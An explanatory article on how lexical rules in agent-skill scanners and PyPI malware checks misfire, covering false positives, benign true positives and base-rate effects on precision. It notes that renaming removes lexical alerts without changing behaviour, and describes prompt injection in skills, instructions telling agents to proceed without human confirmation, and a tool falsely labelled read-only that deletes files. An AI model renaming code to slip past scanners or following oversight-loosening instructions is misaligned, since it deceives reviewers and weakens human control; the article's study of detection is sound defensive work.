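# Name-based rules in automated security scanners and the incentive to rename

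## How scanners judge software by its words

A security scanner is a program that examines other software and reports signs of danger. Companies run scanners on the code their own programmers write and on the packages they download from strangers. More recently, people have begun running them on add-ons for AI agents, which are systems in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, reading files and calling other programs.

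Much automated security scanning relies on *lexical rules*. A lexical rule raises an alert when a file contains a listed word, name or text pattern, without establishing what the software does. A developer can therefore remove the alert either by changing what the program does or by renaming things in it and leaving its behavior alone. Whether renaming is possible depends on what the name is used for.

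### What names do in a program

The names programmers give to variables, functions and other parts of a program make up about two thirds of the characters in the source code of large open-source projects. *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) reports this figure and describes names as implicit documentation for whoever reads the code next. When developers and students were asked to name things in set scenarios, the median probability that two people would pick the same name for the same thing was only 6.9%, although most developers usually understood a name once somebody had chosen it. So a scanner that looks for one particular name is looking for one of many that would have worked as well.

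Changing the names in a program usually makes no difference to how it runs. If a function multiplies `price` by `quantity`, and the programmer changes `price` to `x` everywhere, the function returns the same numbers. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) explains that consistently renaming a local name and all the references to it preserves the operations and the flow of data, though it may change a reader's expectations. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes code as having two channels, the structure that determines its behaviour and the names that convey what the programmer intended.

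Changing names or other text can sometimes change how software behaves. Some programs look things up by name while running or pass names to outside systems, so Shen and colleagues exclude such cases from their renaming experiments. Renaming a function in a public interface breaks other programs that call it. A package installer fetches whatever is registered under the name it is given, so a one-letter difference may bring in someone else's code. Rewording text that a language model reads as instructions can also change what the model does.

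### Agent skills and tool descriptions

An *agent skill* is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to perform a task. Anthropic (2025), the company behind the Claude models, published the format as an open standard in December 2025. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain a file called `SKILL.md`, which opens with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The agent loads every skill's name and description when it starts up, the rest of `SKILL.md` only when it decides that a task calls for the skill, and other files only as it needs them. The specification advises authors to put specific keywords in the description so that agents can tell when the skill is relevant. Rewording the description may therefore change which tasks the agent uses the skill for, without any change to the code.

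A *tool description* serves a similar purpose for a single operation, such as fetching a weather report. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard through which models use outside software. According to its specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition includes a unique name, a description of what the tool does, and a schema of the inputs it takes. The model can choose tools itself based on that information and the user's request. But the program may not do what its definition says. The definition may also include hints, such as that the tool only reads data, and a post on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example of a server that labels a tool read-only and deletes the user's files anyway.

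### Four kinds of evidence

Besides looking at words, a scanner can examine the structure of the code, monitor what the code does when it runs, or check where the code came from.

A tool that examines structure parses the file into a tree of its grammatical parts and inspects them. PyCQA's *Bandit*, which looks for common security problems in Python code, works this way. A more ambitious tool traces the flow of data, checking for example whether the contents of a password file end up in a message to an outside server. Renaming the variables along the way doesn't change that flow. Structural checks may still depend on words, however, since some look for a particular name in certain parts of the tree.

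Observed behaviour comes from running the software, usually in a sealed-off environment, and recording what it does. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious agent skills, used this kind of evidence to confirm 157 of them. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, reviewed the 157 by hand, asking both whether each skill could do harm and whether its author meant to compromise the user, and confirmed only 95 as malicious. A program's behaviour is better evidence than its name, but it does not always reveal the author's intent, and a run shows only what the program did on that occasion.

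*Provenance* is evidence about who made the software and whether anyone altered it on the way to the user. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) describes several sources. Authors can sign their releases cryptographically, and the Sigstore project lets trusted parties make authenticated claims about a piece of software. Reproducible builds let outsiders verify that nobody added anything while building the finished product from source code, though this appears hard to achieve for Python and JavaScript. None of this is strong evidence that the code is safe. In 2018 a new maintainer took control of event-stream, a JavaScript package with nearly two million downloads a week, and added code that took information from Bitcoin wallets. Nearly two months passed before anyone noticed, according to Vu and colleagues.

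### The scanners

Five types of tool appear in what follows, and most of them mix these kinds of evidence.

A *linter* checks source code against rules without running it. The name comes from lint, a program for the C language that Bell Labs released in 1978. Many linters mainly flag style problems and likely mistakes, while a linter called Bandit flags security problems.

A *malware scanner* looks for software built to do harm. It may compare a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) with those of known malware, or search the file for telltale strings. In YARA, a tool for writing such searches, a rule consists of a set of strings and a true-or-false condition. The sample rule in its documentation reports any file that contains at least one of three strings.

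A *dependency scanner* lists the outside packages a program uses and looks them up in databases of known flaws or malware. Some scanners also warn about suspicious package names, or about programs that don't specify the exact version of a package they use.

A *secret scanner* searches code for passwords, access keys and similar credentials that a programmer left in it by accident. It may detect a credential by its format or by the name of the variable that holds it.

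A *skill scanner* vets agent skills before a user installs them or a public catalogue lists them. Ordinary code scanners may miss dangers in a skill's prose, such as *prompt injection*, which is text that tries to turn an agent away from what its user asked for. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that three ordinary code scanners, including Bandit, found between 58% and 68% of the vulnerable skills in a trial on 100 skills, but none of the prompt-injection patterns. A scanner designed for skills, which combined rules with a language model, found 78.6% of those patterns.

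### One rule, step by step

Lexical rules look much alike from one scanner to the next. For its skill scanner, Cisco requires an identifier, a category, a severity, a list of patterns and a description. Aguara, another scanner that accepts rules from its users, also lets them say which types of file to search and which phrases should cancel a match. Here is an invented rule in that style:

```yaml
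id: DEMO_001
description: "Possible theft of data"
category: data_theft
severity: high
targets: ["*.py"]
patterns:
  - type: contains
    value: "steal"
```

Here is an invented file, `stats.py`, from a skill that keeps baseball statistics. In baseball, a runner "steals" a base by reaching it while the pitcher is busy.

```python
def steal_rate(successes, attempts):
    return successes / attempts
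```

The scanner first checks the file's name. The name ends in `.py`, which matches `targets`, so the scanner opens the file and searches it for the letters `steal`. It finds them on the first line, inside `steal_rate`. An exclusion could cancel the match, but the rule has none, so the scanner records a high-severity finding of possible data theft under rule DEMO_001, at line 1 of `stats.py`.

Whoever wrote the rule set its severity to `high` in advance, with some other file in mind, and the scanner copied that rating into its finding about the baseball file. Nobody had looked at the baseball file and judged it highly dangerous.

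Scanners differ in how they turn findings into a verdict. Yang and colleagues report that Cisco's scanner blocks a skill on any finding it rates high or critical, so under that policy a single match is enough to block the baseball skill. On the strict setting they used, a community-run scanner called skillscan-security ignores findings with a confidence below 0.75 and adds up the scores of the rest. It blocks a skill if the total reaches 70 or if any of certain designated rules matches. ClawHub, a public catalogue of skills, has its own engine with a middle verdict, "suspicious", between clean and malicious. The verdict can also depend on the operator's settings. Cisco offers strict, balanced and permissive presets, and lets users change which rules fire and how severe their findings are.

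The finding depends on five letters in the function's name. The function divides one number by another, and the scanner would not have flagged it if its author had called it `success_rate` from the start.

### Counting the errors

The baseball alert is a *false positive*, an alert on something that is not malicious. To say how often a scanner goes wrong one needs a collection of software in which people have already settled which items are malicious. Yang and colleagues assembled one out of agent skills and ran six scanners on it. These are the counts for Cisco's scanner with its language model switched off, so that it relied on fixed rules and some data-flow analysis:

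| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 320 | 566 | 886 |
| Harmless skills | 71 | 520 | 591 |

The scanner flagged 71 of the 591 harmless skills, a *false positive rate* of 12.0%. It flagged 320 of the 886 malicious skills, a *recall* of 36.1%. Of the 391 skills it flagged, 320 were malicious, a *precision* of 81.8%.

None of these figures means much by itself. ClawHub's own engine blocked none of the harmless skills in the same collection, so its precision was perfect, but it caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones. The community-run skillscan-security had a recall of 85.1% but flagged half of the harmless skills. Precision also depends on how much of the collection is malicious. Here 60% of the skills were, and skillscan-security would have far lower precision in a catalogue where nearly everything is harmless.

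### Why lexical rules are popular

Scanners still use fixed rules, despite a recall of 36%, largely because they are faster than language models that can assess the same files. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, ClawHub's engine took 0.05 seconds per skill on average, and three of the four rule-based modes finished within 4 seconds. The fourth took 25 seconds, and the modes that used a language model took between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes.

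This hardly matters for a single skill, but SkillsMP, another public catalogue, indexes more than four million skill files. Scanning four million one at a time would take ClawHub's engine a little over two days. Cisco's scanner, which needs 69 seconds per skill with the cheapest model in the study, would take nearly nine years, so the operator would have to run many scans in parallel. Cost need not be decisive. At the study's prices, one pass over four million skills with a language model would cost from about $1,600 to $2.2 million, depending on the scanner and the model, whereas the rules run on an ordinary computer and incur no model fees.

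Lexical rules also give the same findings every time they run on the same file. That is why Yang and colleagues could rebuild ClawHub's engine from its source code, run it on six skills with published reports, and get the same decisions and supporting findings for all six. A language model is less certain to repeat its findings, so Cisco's *Skill Scanner* has an option to run the model's analysis several times and keep the findings that appear in a majority of runs.

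Finally, a lexical rule is easy to audit. When it fires, a reviewer can compare the rule with the flagged line and see in a few seconds whether the alert makes sense. If the rule is bad, fixing it may take only a one-line edit. A scan without findings is harder to interpret, and Cisco warns its users that it means only that the scanner detected no known threat pattern. An alert, however, includes its reason, which whoever wrote the flagged file can read as easily as the reviewer can.

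## Why a matching word can be a false alarm

The baseball alert was false because "steal" has two meanings, but many false alarms don't involve ambiguous words. A file may describe an attack to warn people about it. A program may read a password because its user asked it to log in somewhere. An instruction may forbid the thing the rule searches for. A better list of words would prevent only some of these alerts.

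### Collisions

In a *collision*, the matched word means something else where the scanner finds it. Python's `compile()` function prepares text to run as code. A program that uses it on text from a stranger may run the stranger's commands, so a rule against careless use of `compile()` makes sense. Python also has `re.compile()`, which programs often use when searching text. It prepares a search pattern and doesn't run any code. According to *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Cisco's skill scanner reported code injection on `re.compile()` because its rule matched any call to `compile()`, whatever came before the name.

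For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks and sort through the alerts. One of them had a customer who sold a product called a drop table, presumably a folding side table. `drop table` is also the database command that deletes a table of data, and attackers try to slip such commands in through ordinary input. Every sale of the product set off the alarm for that attack. The analyst thought the rule was poor but said it had to stay on.

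False matches in agent skills usually involve common words or code. Yang and colleagues traced the wrong verdicts of six skill scanners to their causes and found prompt injection rules that fired on words such as "system" and "policy" used in unrelated senses. One scanner, skillscan-security, flagged an ordinary JavaScript function declaration as code that builds and runs other code.

A rule can also raise a false alarm by failing to match. Cisco's scanner reported that a skill used Bash, the command line, without declaring it. The skill had declared it as `Bash(python3:*)`, but the rule accepted only the exact tool name.

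Programmers can often fix a false match in code once they notice it. A tool that parses the file can tell `compile()` from `re.compile()` because they appear differently in the syntax tree. Prose has no such tree to distinguish the "system" in "system prompt" from the one in "filing system", so a rule for prose needs more context or a reader.

### Mentions

In a *mention*, the word means what the rule's author had in mind, but the text only refers to the danger. For example, a skill's instructions for calling a web service may include a sample command with `Authorization: Basic` and a row of dots in place of the password. *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports that Cisco's scanner flagged examples like this as exposed credentials. The scanner also flagged test files containing lines such as `API_KEY = "test-key-123"`, where the key is made up and gives no access to anything.

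Scanners for agent skills should not try to reduce false alarms by skipping documentation and test files or treating them more leniently, because the agent reads `SKILL.md` as instructions. Of the 632 vulnerabilities that the same study labelled in malicious skills, 532 were in `SKILL.md` files. A scanner therefore has to search the documentation, even though most of the harmless mentions are there too.

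Security tools are the worst affected by false alarms, because a scanner has to list the attack patterns it searches for, and another scanner will find them all in its files. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* lists the five skills with the highest total severity for each of eight skill scanners. Security tools took 12 of the 40 places, including all five for the scanner Caterpillar. One of those five teaches users to recognise malicious skills, and it received 13 findings for describing what to look for.

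### Legitimate uses

In a *legitimate use*, the software does what the alert reports, but for a good reason. ClawCall is a service that makes phone calls for people, such as to book a restaurant table. Its skill sends an API key, a kind of password that identifies a customer's program, to ClawCall's own server. Yang and colleagues found that a scanner had blocked the skill for sending the key, although ClawCall had issued it for that purpose. A skill that sent the same key to somebody else's server would be stealing it. The two skills might differ only in the address, so a reviewer would have to know whose address it was to tell them apart.

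Another example is the command `rm -rf /var/lib/apt/lists/*`, which deletes everything in a folder without asking for confirmation. Cisco's scanner reported it as a destructive operation, which it is, but people who build containers (self-contained packages of software) routinely use it to delete lists that nobody needs after installation.

Better evidence about what a program does will not settle such cases. *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports 157 malicious skills, found by running 4,287 suspicious ones. During the runs, 762 showed at least one warning sign, such as contacting an undocumented server, and two reviewers picked out the 157 from these. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools whose work resembles an attack, such as password managers and programs for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission).

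In the same study, the reviewers sampled 413 of the 4,130 skills that the runs had not confirmed, and judged 93.2% to contain dormant malware and only 4.9% to be legitimate security tools. These results fit badly with the figure above, so the number of legitimate uses among the suspicious skills is uncertain.

### Reversals

In a *reversal*, a rule flags a safeguard because it shares words with the risk. "Never push without confirmation" tells an agent to ask before it sends code changes to a shared repository, but a rule about unsupervised agents would search for "push without confirmation" and flag the line. The rule could exempt lines that contain "never", but it would still flag the safeguard if the author put "Never" in a heading and listed the forbidden acts underneath, as some may do.

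Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, measured how often scanners make this mistake. They took 400 short excerpts from skills, all containing phrases about human oversight, and labelled them by hand, with a language model as a second labeller. In 61 excerpts, the text loosened oversight, for example by telling the agent to go ahead without asking. Of the rest, some tightened it, and many did neither. Sanko and Tian then ran two scanners on the files, Cisco's and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, each with and without help from GPT-5.4. The table shows precision and recall for the text that loosened oversight.

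| | Precision | Recall | Share of flags on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain keyword search | 0.20 | 0.82 | 24% |
| Cisco, rules only | 0.14 | 0.02 | 29% |
| Cisco with GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 13% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 0.21 | 0.21 | 29% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 with the study's own questions | 0.71 | 0.61 | 4% |

For every scanner except Cisco's with GPT-5.4, 23% to 29% of flags were on text that tightened oversight. SkillSpector's rule against agents with too much freedom flagged "do not auto-approve" and "never overwrite silently" as well as their opposites.

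These percentages would probably be lower for skill text in general, since Sanko and Tian chose pieces about oversight. The 29% for Cisco's rules is also unreliable, because the precision and recall imply that the rules flagged only about seven pieces, two of them safeguards. The scanners search for attacks, whereas most instructions that loosen oversight are there for convenience, so it is a little unfair to fault the scanners for low recall. The flags on safeguards are harder to excuse, because an instruction like "do not auto-approve" is neither an attack nor lax supervision.

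In the last row, GPT-5.4 used the human labeller's definitions to judge whether the text concerns human control over the agent, whether it tells the agent to do something or only describes it, and whether it leaves the human with more or less control. The second criterion should catch mentions, and the third should catch reversals. The model scored 0.65 on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scanners together, using the same model, scored 0.36.

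The comparison is somewhat biased in the model's favor, because the model had the marking scheme and the scanners did not. But it suggests that GPT-5.4 could already tell a safeguard from a risk, and that the scanners' prompts had not instructed it to.

### The causes of wrong verdicts

The fullest count of the causes of false alarms comes from the six-scanner trial by Yang and colleagues, which used skills from seven collections. Two of the scanners can run with or without a language model, and the researchers tried three models wherever a scanner needed one, making 16 runs. In these runs, the scanners wrongly blocked a harmless skill 1,445 times. The researchers sorted 2,790 findings by cause, taking up to three from each wrong block, normally the ones that had triggered it.

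| Cause | Share of findings | What the researchers found on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local data | 36% | 47% normal dealings with a service, 39% handling of local data, 14% misread text |
| Code that an attacker might exploit | 19% | 54% used only local inputs, 45% misread code or text, 1% possible vulnerabilities |
| Mismatch between a skill's declared scope and its behaviour | 12% | 43% real mismatches, 18% missing permission lists, 39% wrong or poorly supported |
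| Instruction-like text | 10% | 45% served the skill's task, 40% collisions, 15% possible vulnerabilities |
| Installing software or running remote code | 9% | 34% came from rules for installation commands, most of the rest from guesses about what might go wrong |
| Everything else | 13% | Includes files the scanner could not inspect, outside packages and hidden text |

Yang and colleagues give no overall figure for keyword collisions, and some of their categories combine collisions with mentions, but an estimate is possible. Misread text accounts for 14% of the credential findings, 45% of the exploitable-code findings, 40% of the instruction-like findings and 16 of the 20 findings about hidden text. Together these come to about 507 findings, or 18% of the total. More findings, about 874 or 31% of the total, came from legitimate uses of credentials and local data, in which the skill communicated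 normally with a service or handled local data.

Only 775 of the findings came from scanners running on rules alone, so the table describes skill scanners in general better than lexical rules. Of those 775, 48% involved access to credentials or local data. The researchers do not break down the misread text by type of scanner, so the share of collisions among purely lexical alerts could be well above 18%.

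They also made the harmless skills easier to judge than those in a real catalogue. They counted a skill as harmless only if its author had legitimate intentions and the skill showed no harmful behaviour. They left out skills that behaved riskily despite their authors' good intentions, and skills whose purpose was unclear, because the scanners have no separate verdicts for them, although a scanner in daily use has to deal with both.

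Some findings were about something missing rather than anything in the skill. Cisco's scanner has a rule that blocks a skill when the scanner could inspect too little of it. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 flagged a share-trading skill for not warning users about the risks. The warning might have been a good idea, but leaving it out is not a sign of malice.

### Whose mistake is a benign true positive?

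Security teams often don't count an alert about a legitimate use as a false positive. Microsoft's *suspicious activity guide* for one of its network-monitoring products divides alerts into three classes. A true positive is an alert about a malicious action. A *benign true positive* is an alert about a real action that was not malicious, such as a penetration test. A false positive is an alert about activity that never happened. By these definitions, the ClawCall alert is a benign true positive, and the scanner worked correctly. Yang and colleagues count it as a false positive because the skill was harmless and the scanner blocked it.

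The definition of a false positive greatly affects how good a scanner looks. ramimac.me ran its eight scanners without language models, then had an AI agent compare each of the 40 top-ranked results with the skill's `SKILL.md`. The agent classed none of them as malicious. The benchmark's summary lists 31 benign true positives and 9 false positives, although the labels on the individual entries add up to 35 and 5. On either count, all 40 were false positives under the broad definition, while most were correct detections under Microsoft's.

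These scanners are not always wrong. When the benchmark tested them on three skills known to be malicious, the best scanner detected all three, though two others, including Cisco's, missed them all. The ranking adds up the severity of all of a skill's findings, so big skills with many matches tend to rank higher. One of the top-ranked skills had 3,255 findings, while a small malicious skill with a single critical finding would come nowhere near the top. A high total was therefore a poor guide to malice, but that does not tell us how often an average alert is wrong.

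The agent's labels also show how hard it is to separate false positives from benign true positives. One scanner searches for invisible characters, which attackers can use to hide text. When it found some that only control how an emoji looks, the agent labelled the finding a benign true positive because the characters were there. It could as easily have called the finding a collision. The agent labelled a finding in a cryptocurrency management skill a false positive because financial keywords and access keys are normal in such a skill. It labelled one in an automated trading skill a benign true positive for much the same reason.

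The case for Microsoft's definition is that a correct match should not count as the rule's error. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues about a rule that detects outdated versions of Java. It fires constantly because many companies have them, some on purpose for old systems that need them. One lead analyst put the share of false positives at 99%, but Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these were benign triggers, another interviewee's term for real matches with a legitimate explanation. They argue that calling them false positives makes the technology seem fundamentally flawed.

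Benign triggers are also common outside the interviews. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined 115 million network alerts from four years at an American supercomputing centre and classed 49% as benign triggers. Their classification relied heavily on knowledge of that centre, so a newcomer could not have made it from the alerts alone.

If the alert is right, the mistake must come later, when someone turns it into a verdict. There is some support for this in the skill study. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, one of the six scanners tested, gives each skill a score out of 100 instead of a verdict. Yang and colleagues decided to treat 60 or less as a block, and a single high-severity finding is enough to bring a score that low. A different cut-off would have given the same scanner a different false positive rate. ClawHub's engine blocked no harmless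 skills, but the researchers counted only its "malicious" verdict as a block and let "suspicious" pass. They left out another tool, SkillMD Review, because it reports four things a skill is capable of, without severities, which left nothing to count as a block.

This defence holds only if the wording of the alert goes no further than the evidence. An alert could accurately describe ClawCall's skill as "Sends an API key to a server", but not as "Credential theft", which implies bad intent that a match cannot establish. The invented baseball rule had the same fault.

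The defence also assumes that somebody competent will look at the alert. A security operations centre employs analysts who can ask the customer why an old version of Java is still there. A person about to install a skill may have nothing to go on except SkillSpector's recommendation, which can be "do not install". If a scanner's makers supply a verdict with the alert, they are responsible for both.

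A benign true positive becomes an error when someone treats an ordinary operation as proof of bad intent. The rule's author may do this by calling the operation theft, or the operator may do it by blocking every skill with a high-severity finding. Sanko and Tian recommend that a flag on an instruction that loosens oversight lead to a review instead of a verdict. The same would be sensible for flags on credentials and network access, provided the reviewer asks what the operation is for.

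Yang and colleagues tested something close to this. One of their six scanners, skill-vetter, is itself a skill that guides an AI agent through a security review. They added instructions to address the causes of error they had found, then tested the new version on skills they had not used before. With GPT-5.4 as the reviewer, it wrongly blocked an average of 8.7 of 150 harmless skills, down from 66.3, and missed an average of 6.3 of 150 malicious ones, down from 10.7. On a second collection of the same size, wrong blocks fell from 53 to 15, while misses rose from 1.3 to 2.

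Adjusting a rule's severity is much less effective, because the same operations appear in both malicious and harmless skills. In the main experiment, a skillscan-security rule for undeclared network access fired on 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the harmless ones. The rule has medium severity, which is too low to block a skill by itself. Raising the severity enough to block the malicious skills it flags would also block the harmless ones.

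## How much an alert is worth when malicious software is rare

In the trial by Yang and colleagues, 81.8% of the skills that Cisco's rules flagged were malicious, but so were 60% of all the skills tested. If the same scanner ran on a catalogue where only 1% of the skills were malicious, and it erred at the same rates, about 3% of the skills it flagged would be malicious. The share would fall because there would be far more harmless skills for the scanner to flag by mistake.

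### Deriving precision

A scanner's precision follows from the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. Out of *N* scanned items, *bN* are malicious, and the scanner flags a share *r* of them. The remaining (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and the scanner flags a share *f* of those. Dividing the malicious items flagged by all the items flagged gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

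```
precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)
```

For Cisco's rules in the imagined catalogue, *b* is 0.01, *r* is 0.361 and *f* is 0.12. That gives 0.0036 divided by 0.1224, or about 3%.

Precision is one half when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which for rare malware happens when *f* is roughly *b* × *r*. If one item in a thousand is malicious, a scanner needs a false positive rate of 0.1% or less for half its alerts to be correct. Better recall can't help much because recall can't exceed 100%, while a false positive rate can easily be a hundred times too high.

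The formula can also be written in terms of odds. Before the scan, the odds that an item is malicious are *b* to 1 − *b*, and an alert multiplies them by *r*/*f*, whatever the base rate. This ratio is about 3 for Cisco's rules. Skillscan-security found far more of the malware, but its ratio is only 1.7, so each of its alerts is weaker evidence.

### PyPI's malware checks

In February 2020, the Python Package Index (PyPI), the official public catalogue of Python packages, added an automatic malware check. The check used four YARA rules to search for suspicious imports and function calls in `setup.py`, a file that can run code when someone installs a package. Within two years, PyPI's administrators had switched the check off.

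Vu and colleagues held three interviews in the summer of 2022, two with people from PyPI's maintainer community and one with an academic who studies malware in open-source packages. The sample is small, but fewer than ten people were directly involved in scanning PyPI for malware. Each week at that time, PyPI received about 20,000 new releases and administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at about a minute per alert.

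If the administrators were removing most of the malware, the base rate was about 0.1%. The table shows the results a scanner with perfect recall would have given them.

| False positive rate | False alerts per week | Precision | Time to review all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 3,000 | 0.7% | 50 hours |
| 1% | about 200 | 9% | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 0.1% | about 20 | 50% | 40 minutes |
| 0.01% | about 2 | 91% | 22 minutes |
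| 0.001% | 0.2 | 99% | 20 minutes |

The 20 malicious packages alone would have used up the whole 20 minutes. Even so, the administrators' standard looks stricter than this arithmetic requires. They considered a rate of 0.01% too high, although it would waste only two minutes a week, and wanted at most 0.001%. They wanted an even lower rate for a check that holds a package back until it passes. Besides saving time, they wanted to avoid reviewing alerts in the middle of the night, and a check that blocks packages needs an appeal process for authors it blocks by mistake.

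No tool came close to either figure. Vu and colleagues tested three on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random, and found false positive rates from 15% to 97%. PyPI's own check did best. On `setup.py` files, it flagged 14.9% of the random packages and 58.9% of the malicious ones, so an alert multiplied the odds that a package was malicious by about 4. In a typical week, it would have caught 12 of the 20 malicious packages and raised nearly 3,000 false alerts, so about one alert in 250 would have been right.

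Some scans flagged a smaller share of malicious packages than of other packages. Bandit4Mal, a version of the Bandit linter adapted to look for malware, flagged 66.7% of the malicious packages and 70.2% of the random ones, so an alert from it was very weak evidence that a package was harmless. When PyPI's check searched every Python file instead of just `setup.py`, it flagged 85.7% of the malicious packages and 94.2% of the popular ones. This was probably because the popular packages had about 115 Python files each and the malicious ones about eight, which gave a lexical rule more chances to match in the popular packages.

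Ignoring packages with fewer than four alerts would have made PyPI's check on `setup.py` files miss all the malware and still raise some false alarms. The check never raised more than three alerts for a malicious package, but it raised 45 for one harmless package.

The benchmark could show that these tools failed the administrators' standard, but it was too small to show that a better tool met it. With 986 random packages, a single false alert is a false alert rate of 0.1%. Measuring a rate of 0.001% would take several hundred thousand packages known to be harmless.

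### Better detectors

Detectors for PyPI have improved much since then. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that users differ in how many false alarms they can tolerate. Its detector counts several hundred features of a package, such as calls to sensitive functions, web addresses and encoded strings. Many of these are lexical, but no single match decides the verdict. A machine-learning model combines the counts into a score, and the operator chooses how high a score must be to raise an alert.

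They tried the detector on 91,949 releases that appeared on PyPI over 37 days in the spring of 2025, of which they counted 216 as malicious. These are the results at five settings:

| Maximum false positive rate | Malicious releases found | False alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 0.8% | 96% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% | 83% |
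| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% | 43% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 69% | 36% |

Montaruli and colleagues recommend the 0.1% setting for PyPI, at which the detector raised about two false alerts a day. They estimate that reviewing these would take 15 minutes a week, within the 20 minutes that administrators offered in 2022. But administrators have to review the true alerts as well to find out which are false, and those add about 17 minutes. The detector also missed 124 of the 216 malicious releases. PyPI's administrators had said they could accept misses, since many malicious packages have almost no downloads, but the figure shows how much malware a detector may have to miss to keep its alerts believable.

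The recall may be even lower than 43%. The researchers compiled their list of malicious releases from two public databases and their own review of the detector's alerts, so they would have counted as harmless any malicious release that everyone overlooked.

The detector also scanned 1,596 releases for a large software company, all of packages the company used. The 10% setting was practical because there was so little to scan. It produced 46 alerts in 37 days, all false, because none of the packages had been attacked. Precision was zero, yet reviewing the alerts would have taken someone less than ten minutes a week. On PyPI, the same setting produced 9,152 false alerts. An operator can't judge whether a scanner is usable from precision alone, because the workload also depends on how many items there are to scan.

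The effect of the base rate is easiest to see in a detector that has been tested both in a laboratory and in live use. *MALGUARD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns which function calls are central to malicious packages. Its precision was 99.6% on a test collection that was about half malicious. When run on 64,348 packages newly uploaded to PyPI, it flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed 113 of those as malicious, a precision of 78%.

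The detector's precision fell on PyPI because malicious packages made up perhaps one in 500 packages there, compared with half of the test collection. Its false positive rate also fell. Its results on the test collection imply a rate of about 0.4%, while on PyPI it flagged only 31 harmless packages, or about 0.05%. Nobody reviewed the packages it didn't flag, so its recall on PyPI is unknown.

Of the 31 false alerts, 25 were for demonstration packages that people had uploaded as tests. The other six were for pranks, including one that pops up "Crazy Thursday" messages. Gao and colleagues also reported the pranks to PyPI, so a less strict reviewer might have counted those six alerts as correct.

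### How PyPI handles malware now

PyPI still relies mainly on outsiders to find malware. Security companies and independent researchers scan its packages, sort through the false alarms and report what remains. Vu and colleagues thought this arrangement worked well because a researcher who wants to publicise a discovery will put up with far more false alarms than a volunteer administrator will. However, administrators were wary of paying for reports in case someone planted malware to collect the payment.

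Very few uploads to PyPI lead to a malware report. People uploaded more than 3.9 million files in 2025, or about 75,000 a week. That year, according to PyPI (2025), its staff and volunteers processed more than 2,000 malware reports, or about 40 a week, and dealt with 92% of them within a day. The number of reports is rising. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counts more than 2,800 since the previous year's conference.

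PyPI has also made mistakes less harmful. Administrators used to have little choice but to delete a reported project, which is very hard to undo. Since August 2024 they have been able to quarantine it instead, so that nobody can install it and its owner can't change it until an administrator restores or deletes it. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that administrators had quarantined about 140 projects by the end of that year and restored only one, whose owner had broken a rule against obfuscated code and then fixed the problem. Administrators chose which projects to quarantine, and PyPI gives no count of the reports they turned down, so these figures don't show what share of all reports were right.

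At that time PyPI was planning to quarantine projects automatically once enough credible people had reported them, for instance two trusted researchers, or one trusted researcher and one ordinary user. A second report can make an alert much more reliable. Suppose two scanners each catch 90% of malware and flag 1% of harmless packages. At a base rate of 0.1%, the formula gives an alert from either one a precision of 8%. If their errors are independent, 81% of the malware but only 0.01% of the harmless packages will be flagged by both, and the precision of a joint alert is 89%. Real scanners' errors are rarely independent, since a harmless password manager flagged by one will probably be flagged by another. But PyPI asks for reports from people, who should have looked at the package before reporting it.

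Automatic quarantine was working by the spring of 2026, when attackers added credential-stealing code to two popular packages, litellm and telnyx. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine of telnyx without an administrator, 3 hours and 42 minutes after the attackers uploaded their version. Nearly half of that time passed before anyone reported the compromised version. PyPI took two and a half hours to quarantine litellm, during which users downloaded the compromised versions more than 119,000 times. Waiting for people to confirm an alert makes it much more reliable, but even a short wait exposes many users when a package is this popular.

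### How many skills do catalogues flag?

Nobody knows the base rate of malicious agent skills, but any assumed base rate sets a ceiling on a scanner's precision, even if its recall and false positive rate are unknown. A scanner can't correctly flag more malicious skills than the catalogue contains, so its precision is at most the base rate divided by the share of skills it flags. If 2% of a catalogue is malicious and the scanner flags 40% of it, at most 5% of the flags can be correct.

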